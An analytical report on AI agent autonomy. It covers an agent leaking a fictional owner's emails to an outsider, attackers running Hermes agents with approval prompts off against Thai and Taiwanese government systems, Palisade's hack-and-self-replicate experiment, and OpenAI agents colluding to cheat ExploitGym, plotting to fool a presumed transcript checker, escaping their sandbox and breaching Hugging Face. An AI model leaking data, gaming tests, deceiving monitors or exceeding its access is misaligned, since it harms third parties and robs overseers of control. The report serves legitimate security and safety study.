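The agents' passivity didn't make them safe, because an agent that seldom acts unprompted can still do a lot of harm if it obeys whoever prompts it. Shapira and colleagues use a six-level scale of autonomy on which an agent at level 3 recognises when a task is beyond it and hands over to a human. They place their agents' understanding at level 2, although the agents took level 4 actions, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

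The passivity may also be temporary, because it depends on the model, and the owner can replace the model without changing any permissions. Someone who gave an agent shell access in February, when it mostly waited, might switch to a stronger model in the autumn and find that the agent does much more with the same access. The owner would have chosen the new model, but may never have considered whether they were comfortable giving it a shell. Six agents on two models from early 2026 can't show how later models behave, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

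### A mailbox and the people who write to it

For one test, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, a graphic designer called Danny, and put made-up correspondence in his mailbox. One email contained Danny's bank account and Social Security numbers. Another contained a personal secret about someone called Natalie.

The mailbox was Danny's, so he could let Jarvis read it, sort it and reply in his name, just as he could have asked a secretary to open his post. His permission covered messages other people had written, including the email about Natalie that Jarvis read.

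But Danny couldn't consent on Natalie's behalf. People who confide in a friend by email expect the friend to read it, and haven't agreed to let an agent pass it on or a model provider receive a copy. A model running on Danny's own computer wouldn't send the email to a provider, so the setup with the fewest outside controls may be the most private for the people who write to him.

A researcher with no authority over Jarvis then asked it about Danny's recent mail. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but later disclosed the whole email that contained it. It also supplied a complete list of 18 recent conversations, including the one about Natalie. Danny had given Jarvis access to the mailbox, and Jarvis in effect gave the researcher access too, without being entitled to. Unlike Danny, who took a risk by connecting his mailbox, Natalie had no part in that decision.

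It isn't clear who should answer for a leak like this. According to the TechRadar article, accountability stays with the people and organisations that granted the access. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever built the agent without better safeguards.

Owners have run into similar limits outside the laboratory. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore its capabilities and connect to platforms for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on an experimental dating site, MoltMatch, and was screening potential matches. Luo could have authorised the profile, but he said he hadn't asked for it and that it didn't represent him well. Someone had also built a profile on the site from photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent, which no owner could have authorised.

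In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent on Opus 4.6 that was, in his words, "hacking an Australian gym-booking website". The agent reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third, apparently in a queue. An owner can lend an agent their gym login, but only the gym can decide who moves up, so if the agent got past the site's controls, it seized that power.

### Taking the access back

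Owners can withdraw what they have given by shutting down the agent, revoking a login or telling it to stop. In the study, this worked when the owner was paying attention. One researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave its Discord server. Ash repeatedly promised to go, but stayed after its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash.

An owner can lose control of the agent to an attacker. According to Xataka, 42,000 OpenClaw installations were at one point exposed to the internet, and a flaw in the software let an attacker take over a personal installation with a single click. Skills, the add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks, are another risk. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of them in OpenClaw's store and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. The project later began working with VirusTotal to scan skills for malware. Criminals have also used OpenClaw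 themselves, including in intrusions into Thai and Taiwanese government systems.

Incoming messages can be dangerous too, even without a break-in. A model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an email in the same stream and can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can email the account may therefore be able to influence the agent, and the owner may never see the instruction it followed. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of current agents that better engineering may not remove.

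Other parties can withdraw only what belongs to them. Moltbook suspended Ash's account for a while, which stopped it from posting there but didn't affect its email. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Employees could still install it on their home computers and connect it to their own accounts.

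## The intrusions into Thai and Taiwanese government systems

OpenClaw users mostly give their agents access to accounts they have the right to share. In the summer of 2026, three security companies described people who had used similar agents to target other people's computers. Hunt.io reported an intrusion into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Dream, an Israeli firm, reported one against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported on a lone hacker in China who goes by knaithe.

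All three companies worked from files they found online, including records the agents left of their work. Such files are good evidence of what an agent did, but weaker evidence of what happened to the victims, who have said little. The companies also sell protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to compare their descriptions with the logs.

### Hermes and its YOLO mode

All three operations used Hermes, an open-source agent program that the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026. It is a harness for a personal assistant, much like OpenClaw. According to Tech Times' *Nous Research's Hermes Agent Dethrones OpenClaw* (2026), Hermes overtook OpenClaw on OpenRouter on 10 May, when it processed 224 billion tokens to OpenClaw's 186 billion that day.

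Hermes normally asks for its operator's approval before running a risky command. The operator can turn off these prompts with a documented setting called YOLO mode, either at launch or mid-session. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) quotes the project's guidance to use the mode only in "trusted, sandboxed environments". Even in YOLO mode, Hermes blocks commands that would wipe the machine it is running on, but this safeguard doesn't protect anyone the operator attacks.

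YOLO mode does much the same thing as AutoGPT's continuous mode did in 2023, and came with a similar warning. The main difference is that the models had become far better at using a computer.

### Thailand's finance ministry

Between 9 and 13 July, Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko found three open folders on a server in Hong Kong. The folders held 585 files, including stolen passwords, malware, attack scripts and Hermes logs. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the researchers traced the activity back to at least mid-to-late June.

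*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length from Hunt.io's report, which calls the attack "largely driven by Hermes". The recovered files support a narrower claim. The operator was already inside the ministry's network before the agent started, and nobody knows how they got in. Someone had written scripts for particular internal systems and built a list of likely passwords from the ministry's department abbreviations. The Hacker News concludes that the human did the work that required knowing the target.

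Five log files record the agent's activity. The agent examined ministry machines for ways to gain fuller control of them, read the results, decided what to check next and continued without asking anyone. It also followed the operator's instruction to catalogue a folder of performance reviews and personnel records going back to 2012, which belonged to the Office of the Permanent Secretary. Xakep's *Министерство финансов Таиланда атаковали с помощью ИИ-агента Hermes* (2026), an article in the Russian security press, stresses that nothing suggests the agent chose the target, discovered a new flaw or successfully exploited an old one.

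It is also unclear how much damage the operator did. Hunt.io found no evidence that the catalogued files left the network. The server held 62 builds of a backdoor called Hades, but the researchers couldn't show that any reached a ministry computer. OKDiario's *Unos hackers usan una IA en modo sin supervisión* adds that some of the recovered session data could exist even if nobody had logged in to an account.

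The ministry has not acknowledged a breach and did not answer The Record's request for comment. Thailand's computer emergency team and its cybersecurity agency received Hunt.io's findings on 15 July and acknowledged them the same day, according to the disclosure note in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1669*. Thai officials later announced stronger defences against AI agents without mentioning the case. The public evidence for the intrusion therefore comes only from Hunt.io and Diachenko. It's fairly solid, since the scripts contain the names of the ministry's internal systems and the files include a tool for controlling one of its web servers remotely.

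The researchers did not name a hacking group. They judged, with low-to-medium confidence, that the operator speaks Chinese or knows it well. They based this on the server's history, its location, Chinese-language traces and a key for a Chinese search engine that catalogues internet-connected machines. None of this shows that a government was behind the attack.

### Twelve waves against Taiwan

Dream published its report on 12 August, after recovering an archive of 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by Tenable, dates the campaign to 1–4 July and, like Dream, divides it into 12 waves. The attackers ran a team of agents, each with its own target or task. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) reports that Dream saw agents labelled A to Q, with at most eight working at once.

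According to Dream, the agents started from one government portal and mapped 21 systems connected to it. They compromised 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, a Reuters story published by Channel NewsAsia, traces the records to the justice ministry.

Accounts of the later waves vary. Tenable writes that the operation expanded to "reach" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Channel NewsAsia says only that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities, and Exploring ChatGPT also describes reconnaissance. The more cautious wording is safer, because scanning a system falls well short of entering it.

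Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a statement the day after Dream's report. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) treats the statement as a response to the same incident. The ministry confirmed that it had detected an "abnormal attack" on government agencies in July, that the attack came from overseas, and that the hackers had worked manually with help from agents such as OpenClaw. It had issued warnings from 20 July, and it said the affected agencies had dealt with the problem.

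This is more than the Thai government has confirmed, but the counts of systems, accounts and records still come only from Dream. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters or to name the government.

The public evidence doesn't establish that the attacks came from China, though many headlines imply a firmer attribution. The Financial Times called the attackers suspected China-linked hackers, but Dream has not attributed the campaign to any hacking group or to the Chinese government. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* notes that the ministry's statement did not mention China. A Chinese origin is still plausible because Taiwan often reports attacks from China.

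### A lone hacker and DeepSeek

The agent in the knaithe case did less harm than those in the other two cases, but the case is the best documented of the three. Unit 42 places the hacker in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, in a report that Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates to 30 July. The hacker used Hermes with a DeepSeek model and sent it orders over Telegram.

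Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May. The agent chose a software product with a publicly known flaw, looked for installations of it and tried to break into one. The attempt failed because of how the owner had configured the software. The agent gave up on that product, compared ten families of software and chose a more popular one. Of 25,209 installations in China, it sampled about 100, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It couldn't break into any of the three, because the attack needed a page that anyone could open and the pages it found required a login. The log ends after the agent checked more than 50 others without success.

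The hacker did better by hand than with the agent. Outside the agent's sessions, they stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. They spent several days on a government body in Malaysia.

Secondary reports have conflated these two halves. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes the agent as exploiting vulnerabilities against 460 targets. Unit 42 counts 460 targets that the hacker attempted by all methods, and every confirmed success was manual. OpenAI's Codex may have helped with some of those successes, since the hacker had given it access to the folders where they developed their attacks, but no chat logs survived to confirm or rule this out.

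Unit 42 writes that the system did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That seems overstated, since the search contacted about 40 machines and got into none of them.

The agent also exposed the whole operation. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server from the hacker's home folder, which put their target lists, session logs and passwords for AI services online. The hacker had been careful to cover their tracks elsewhere, and might have noticed which folder the agent was about to share if the prompts had been on.

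### Which models, and where they ran

The model is known only in the knaithe case. Unit 42's configuration records show that the agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's own API, although they don't include the exact model version.

| Operation | Harness | Model | Where the model ran | Provider that could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai finance ministry | Hermes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
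| Taiwanese government | Hermes and OpenClaw | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| knaithe's agent | Hermes | DeepSeek, version not given | DeepSeek's service | DeepSeek |

People have cited all three as cases of AI that nobody could switch off. IANS Research attributes the knaithe campaign to freely available open-weight models with no built-in guardrails. The hacker could have run DeepSeek's published weights privately, but didn't. DeepSeek received every request the agent made and could have refused to answer, just as OpenAI could have refused ChaosGPT.

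The Hacker News makes a similar slip about Thailand. It contrasts the case with a Chinese group's use of Claude Code for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and ended by banning the group's accounts. Hermes ran on the operator's own machine, it says, so "there was no account to ban". That is true of Nous Research, which supplied only the harness, but another company may have supplied the model. Hermes can send its requests to an outside service, as knaithe's copy did, and the OpenRouter figures show that a great many people use it that way. The published findings don't show whether the Thai operator had an account with a model provider or used a private copy of a model.

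Reports on Taiwan have confused harnesses with models more directly. The opening of CyberScoop's article, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* reproduces, says the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models". The article then names Hermes and OpenClaw, which it correctly calls frameworks. TechRadar's headline said the attack was "fully open source". Dream's report may have encouraged this confusion by beginning with the general point that capable reasoning is now available in open weights. But Exploring ChatGPT's summary of the report says that nobody knows which model powered the operation.

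The eight agents may all have used the same model, because a harness can start eight agents with different instructions and send all their requests to one model. The attackers could also have used several models.

Dream says the attackers in the Taiwanese case got past safety guardrails by presenting the work as an authorised penetration test, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They presumably wouldn't have bothered with a model whose refusals had been removed, so they probably weren't using one. They could still have been using either a hosted model or an ordinary open-weight model on their own hardware.

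### How autonomous the agents were

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* makes the strongest claim about the autonomy of the Taiwan attack in its title. CyberScoop used "near-autonomous" in its headline, and the Taiwanese government described a hybrid of manual and agent-assisted work. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, agreed with the government. He told Reuters that somebody had to choose the victim and set the objective, and that "a capable operator" was in charge.

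Much of the disagreement comes from using different meanings of autonomy. In the everyday sense, the agents had a lot of it. In Thailand the approval prompts were off. In Taiwan the agents ranked possible routes, changed course when one failed and looked online for alternatives, according to Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar. Thomas was talking about who decided to attack at all, and there is no sign that an agent made that decision in any of the three cases. OKDiario makes the same distinction, describing the Thai agent as autonomous in execution but not in intention.

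The knaithe agent had the widest discretion on record, because it chose which software products and victims to attack. But Unit 42 says it could not recover any operator input beyond the first task, so the hacker may have given more. None of the agents was autonomous by Ferreira's stricter definition, provided that each operator could still recall its agent.

The human work also included building the system. Dream warned that an operation like the Taiwanese one "takes more work than 'just' running a model" and needs careful adjustment. The logs don't show how many hours someone spent on that beforehand.

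A later case suggests that an operator can still be very busy when an agent does the skilled work. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarises research by the security company SOCRadar on a French-speaking hacker who used Hermes against more than 50 European targets in November. The hacker had so little skill that he couldn't find his own output files. His agent wrote the attack programs, and he obtained an insurer's customer database and files from 13 town halls. But he typed 1,801 orders in nine days, or about 200 a day.

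### A grant and a seizure at once

The operators had no right to most of what they gave their agents. The Thai operator could install Hermes on a rented server and turn off the prompts without anyone else's agreement, just as an OpenClaw owner can on a laptop. The operator therefore granted the agent its autonomy, and the ministry had no say in it.

Only the ministry, however, could grant access to its files, and it hadn't. The operator had broken in first and then put the agent to work inside, so the agent got its access from someone with no right to give it. This looks like an ordinary grant from the operator's side, but from the ministry's side the agent seized everything it touched.

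If Dream is right, the agents in Taiwan went further, because they compromised accounts themselves instead of only using access a human had already obtained. They still did so on their operators' instructions. All three cases therefore differ from the Hugging Face intrusion that same July, in which OpenAI's agents broke in against their operator's wishes.

Although knaithe's agent had as much autonomy as its operator could give it, that autonomy did not get it past any login page. It ended the session with no authority over the systems it had tried to enter and no access to them.

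Approval prompts would have done little to protect the victims, because the operator answers them and the operator wanted the attack to succeed. Leaving prompts on would have slowed the Thai operator, who would have had to click yes each time, but it would not have protected the ministry. Prompts protect other people only when the person answering them cares about those people or fears getting caught.

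The AI Incident Database's entries on Thailand and Taiwan list Nous Research among the alleged developers of the systems involved, and the Taiwanese entry adds Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw. Neither could have stopped the attacks once the software was on the operators' machines. A model provider might have been able to, but the entries can't name one because nobody knows who it was. The company that rented out the server in the Thai case could also have shut it down if it had known how the server was being used.

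### What would have stopped them

A provider could have stopped the agents by refusing to run the model, or the target could have kept them out.

The knaithe case partly tested provider refusal. Besides Hermes, the hacker had set up Codex and Claude Code, loosened the permission settings on their own machine and sent the traffic for both through an intermediary. The local settings did not affect the companies' own safeguards. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

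OpenAI did what a provider is supposed to do, but the hacker could still use DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks the Western safeguards probably pushed the hacker towards a more permissive model. This inference is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because the hacker's recorded use of Claude Code was little more than checking the connection.

DeepSeek could have ended the 7 May session by refusing the next request, and nothing in Unit 42's account suggests it did. A refusal might not have delayed the hacker for long. They had already configured another tool to use Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and they could have rented DeepSeek's published weights from another host. Providers could stop an operator like this only if nearly all of them refused and the operator lacked the hardware or skill to run a good model privately.

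In the Taiwan case, a provider, if one was involved, would also have had trouble telling the attackers from professional penetration testers, who send many of the same requests. Legitimate testers have the target's consent, but a provider can't confirm that from the text it receives, and the attackers falsely claimed to have permission. A provider could require proof of consent before allowing such work, though this would put some burden on honest testers. An operator running a private copy of the model would not face that check.

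Security at the target worked better in these cases. Ordinary settings and login requirements stopped knaithe's agent every time it tried to break in. Unit 42 says the agent failed narrowly and warns that it would have breached targets with weaker default settings. That's probably right, and it means that the owners' choices decided the outcome even after the operator had let the agent act freely. The same hacker did break into other systems manually, so their owners' security was not enough.

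According to Hogue-Spears, every confirmed path into the Taiwanese systems came from "familiar identity and API failures", and the agents invented no techniques. The government might have kept them out with known security measures. Faster detection would also have helped, because the ministry's warnings began on 20 July, 16 days after the campaign ended by Dream's dates.

It is harder to say what would have protected the Thai ministry, because it isn't known how the operator got in. Some of the operator's scripts depended on a database service that accepts any password until its owner changes the setting, and the published evidence doesn't establish whether the ministry had changed it. Changing the setting might have limited the operator's reach, but the operator was already in the network by then.

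These cases may not be typical of attackers who use agents. The companies learned about them because the operators' files ended up online. The same happened with the French-speaking hacker and with a later campaign described in VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, in which one operator ran 66 operations from a single exposed server. More careful attackers would leave less behind. However, BushidoToken, a threat researcher who follows ransomware groups daily, found in November that smaller crews were trying out attack agents, while affiliates of the leading groups, such as Akira and Qilin, mostly were not (*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, 2026).

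If that pattern holds, free agent software will at first add weak attackers rather than improve strong ones. Weak attackers tend to depend on flaws that owners could already have fixed. The French-speaking hacker got into the insurer through a dashboard flaw that had been public since 2023. If the insurer had installed the update, his agent would have needed another way in.

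## The Palisade replication experiment

The attackers in Thailand and Taiwan used agents against other people's computers, but none of the published findings describes an agent installing a copy of itself on one. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of whether agents could do that. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test machine and start a working AI agent there, which could then attack the next machine. In earlier experiments by other teams, models had copied themselves onto machines they already had access to, whereas Palisade's agents had to break in first.

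### What the agents had to do

The researchers built four small web applications, each with one deliberate security flaw and no defences around it. In a typical run the agent started on one simulated machine, and a second machine ran one of the applications. The agent had to:

1. find the flaw and use it to get a login for the second machine;
2. log in and take full control;
3. transfer a model's weights and a harness;
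4. start the model and check that it answered.

The prompt identified the target but not its vulnerability. The agents had ordinary command-line tools and ran without needing approval for their actions. The Qwen models ran in Codex or Qwen's own coding program in YOLO mode. A run counted as a success once the new model answered a request, whether or not it went on to attack anything.

### Success rates

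| Model | What it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |

These figures are for the first target. Qwen3.5-122B did worse on later targets, with 9% on the second and 6% on the third, so its rate often appears as 6–19%.

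The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. The higher figures probably better reflect what a determined operator could achieve, because Air and colleagues got past Qwen's refusals by describing the task differently.

They also write that the small Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, which is too strong. Twelve successes in 36 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 also had a harder task, because it had to install the larger Qwen model, about 119 GB of files, in a single session. Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller files and could pass the copying to a second agent.

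Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 nine months apart, and the improvement between them is too large to be chance. Very little of it came from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got the model working in two. Opus 4.6 took control 35 times and got the model working 29 times. It was much better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine. This is ordinary system administration, and developers have every reason to make their models good at it.

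### A closed model that installs an open one

The Qwen agents copied themselves, but Claude and GPT couldn't, because they run on company servers and an agent that uses them through an API never has access to their weights. Palisade therefore put Qwen3.5-122B's weights on the starting machine and told the closed models to install those. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but "self-replication" is the wrong word for this, since each success produced a Qwen agent that was worse at the task than Opus.

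Anthropic could have stopped Opus 4.6 mid-run by cutting off Palisade's account, but it couldn't have stopped the Qwen agent that Opus had just installed, because that agent ran entirely on the new machine. So an operator can use a closed model to set up an open one that doesn't need a provider.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists four things an agent would need to do to replicate in the wild, one of which is obtaining its own weights. This should be hard for closed models, because their developers guard the weights closely. An agent that installs a published model instead doesn't need to do this.

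In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that Qwen was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of using the weights on the starting machine. Air and colleagues hadn't suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, offers the weights to everyone, so the agent didn't seize them. An agent can download open weights without anyone's further consent, though people usually discuss them as something a person downloads to run an agent.

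Hugging Face could in principle block such a download, but that wouldn't have affected most of the successful runs, in which the agent copied the weights directly from one machine to the next.

A criminal who wants the same job done on many machines may not care which model does it. An AI system trying to preserve itself would gain less from the substitution, because only its instructions would survive, and a weaker model would carry them out.

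### What Palisade gave and what the agents took

Palisade gave each agent a starting machine, a set of tools, an instruction and the freedom to act without approval. The default prompt stated that the agent had "full permissions to execute any command". The agent itself then obtained the target's login, took control of the target machine and used its processors to run a model.

Palisade controlled the targets and wanted the agents to break in, so this wasn't strictly a seizure. But the targets stood in for a stranger's computer, and outside the laboratory the same actions would be a seizure regardless of the prompt. In one version of the prompt, Palisade told the agent that a client had given written permission for a security test. The attackers in Taiwan reportedly used the same pretext.

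### Whether the first grant covers the copies

In most of the multi-stage tests, a human was involved between stages. The researchers saved the state of a captured machine and used their own software to launch the next attack from it. They also tested whether the agents could continue the chain of attacks themselves, and this worked in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B.

In the best-known run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread unaided to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. On each new machine, the agent installed its weights and harness, passed on the original prompt and started the new copy. Palisade ended the run after the third break-in, with the last copy still working.

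A human had decided in advance that the second and third attacks would happen, although nobody approved either one separately. The prompt included an instruction for each agent to pass it on, and the researchers had set up every machine so that the same address led to the next target. AutoGPT users could also approve commands in advance, but they chose how many. In Palisade's test, the original grant covers the copies because the researchers planned the chain and were entitled to offer every machine in it.

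An operator who released such an agent on the internet could pass on an instruction in the same way, and would be as responsible for the copies as someone who writes an ordinary computer worm is for the machines it infects. But the operator couldn't give the copies authority over the machines they run on, because the operator never had any. Unlike the Thai operator's agent, which ran on a rented server, a copy on a hijacked machine doesn't even have permission to run there.

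Withdrawing the grant would be harder too. Palisade's prompt didn't tell the copies to report back or wait for a signal to stop, so an operator who used it and then shut down the first agent could leave the others running. Under Ferreira's stricter definition, copies that nobody can recall are autonomous, even if they follow a human's orders exactly. The owner of each captured machine could switch off the copy on it, but Min (2026) points out in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that this isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere.

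The experiment gives little reason to rely on a copy refusing to continue. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first stage, never in 114 runs at the second, and 78% of the time at the third. Air and colleagues attribute the high rate at the third stage to the target's name appearing in the prompt. If they're right, the refusals depended on wording and had little to do with how far the chain had run beyond human supervision.

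If an agent copied itself unprompted, the operator's grant wouldn't cover even the first copy. Palisade didn't test for this. Its experiment measured the ability to replicate, not the tendency, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes. Evidence on the tendency is mixed. Air and colleagues note that AISI found no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also cite a 2025 study in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster.

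### Weak targets and large files

Security experts mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he said that even a medium level of monitoring could make the outcome far less scary. He added that malware has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knows, nobody has done this in the wild with a locally run language model.

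Others objected to the framing. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, described the work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic concern than a model roaming the internet.

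The paper concedes much of this. It says that the flaws were easy to exploit, that real applications rarely store logins where the test applications did, and that the agents were told which machine to attack. It predicts that the main obstacle in practice will be finding machines that an agent can reach, break into and run a model on.

O'Reilly also argued that moving 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in would be too easy to detect. This is a good objection for most companies, but a weaker one for the machines an agent like this would need, which often belong to people who work with AI and routinely transfer large models. Air and colleagues add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically need ten days to detect an intruder. The ten-day figure may not apply, because it comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, which seldom involve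 so much data.

Palisade's public simulator is less convincing. The Decoder reports that in the simulator's scenario, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, given unlimited targets as weak as those in the test. Palisade calls this an upper limit, but the number looks too high even for that, because the replicas Opus installed were Qwen, not Opus. If every agent makes one attempt every 45 minutes, an 81% success rate gives about 13,000 agents after twelve hours, while Qwen3.5-122B's 19% rate gives about 16.

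The paper concludes that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical", which is fair if it means only that AI can do this under easy conditions. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it didn't test defended networks or an agent acting against its operator's wishes.

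### Later experiments

Palisade published its code, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Two other groups have since built related systems.

In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of a worm that runs on a small open-weight model. The researchers released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses and left it alone for a week each time. It spread to about 20 machines on average, and the longest chain of infections was seven generations. Unlike Palisade's agents, it had to choose its own targets among many kinds of device. On machines too weak to run a model, the worm sent its requests to a model on a stronger machine it had already captured. Because the model ran on captured machines, no company could refuse the requests.

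This answers part of the objection about artificial targets, though the researchers had planted the weaknesses. They have restricted access to the worm's code for safety reasons, which makes the result harder to check.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looked at cheap household devices such as TV boxes. Their October study for Anthropic found that small models could already do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that the work matched similar findings but that nobody had independently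 verified it.

Its most successful test involved the same kind of substitution as Palisade's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices and stayed on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model from Meta, on them instead.

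## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Palisade's agents broke into machines because the researchers told them to, and the attackers in Thailand and Taiwan gave their agents similar orders. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, although OpenAI had set them a different task and tried to keep them off the internet. The models were closed. OpenAI had trained them, ran them on its own machines and chose their tasks, so it was their developer, provider and operator.

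Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote out before acting.

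The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What OpenAI allowed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a "flag", a secret string that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

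Each agent could run commands inside its own sandbox and download software from a package server on OpenAI's network, but it had no direct internet access. It was allowed to attack its assigned target only through the specified flaw, and the instructions warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI also intended each agent to work without contact with the others.

OpenAI could have relaxed any of these limits, but it had no authority to let the agents into Hugging Face's computers, because those belonged to another company.

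### What the agents did

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI said there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimated that an even larger share, 30–40%, were impossible. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Agents that got stuck began searching for a way to cheat, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

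On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on the server asking other agents for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues believe that submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and thought that a second model would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this second model, although OpenAI wasn't using one. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to ruin their own runs because the results might help the rest.

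The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them to the board. After another agent confirmed a way into the company's servers the next morning, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in.

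About 700 of the 1,200 agents eventually joined the attack. Most of the others probably didn't join because they had stopped running before it started, not because they refused. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private datasets and a large number of passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

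The agents exceeded their permission in stages. OpenAI had let them use the package server to download software, but they also used it to talk to one another. They then exploited flaws in the server to get internet access, which OpenAI had denied them. At Hugging Face, they took access that OpenAI had no right to give.

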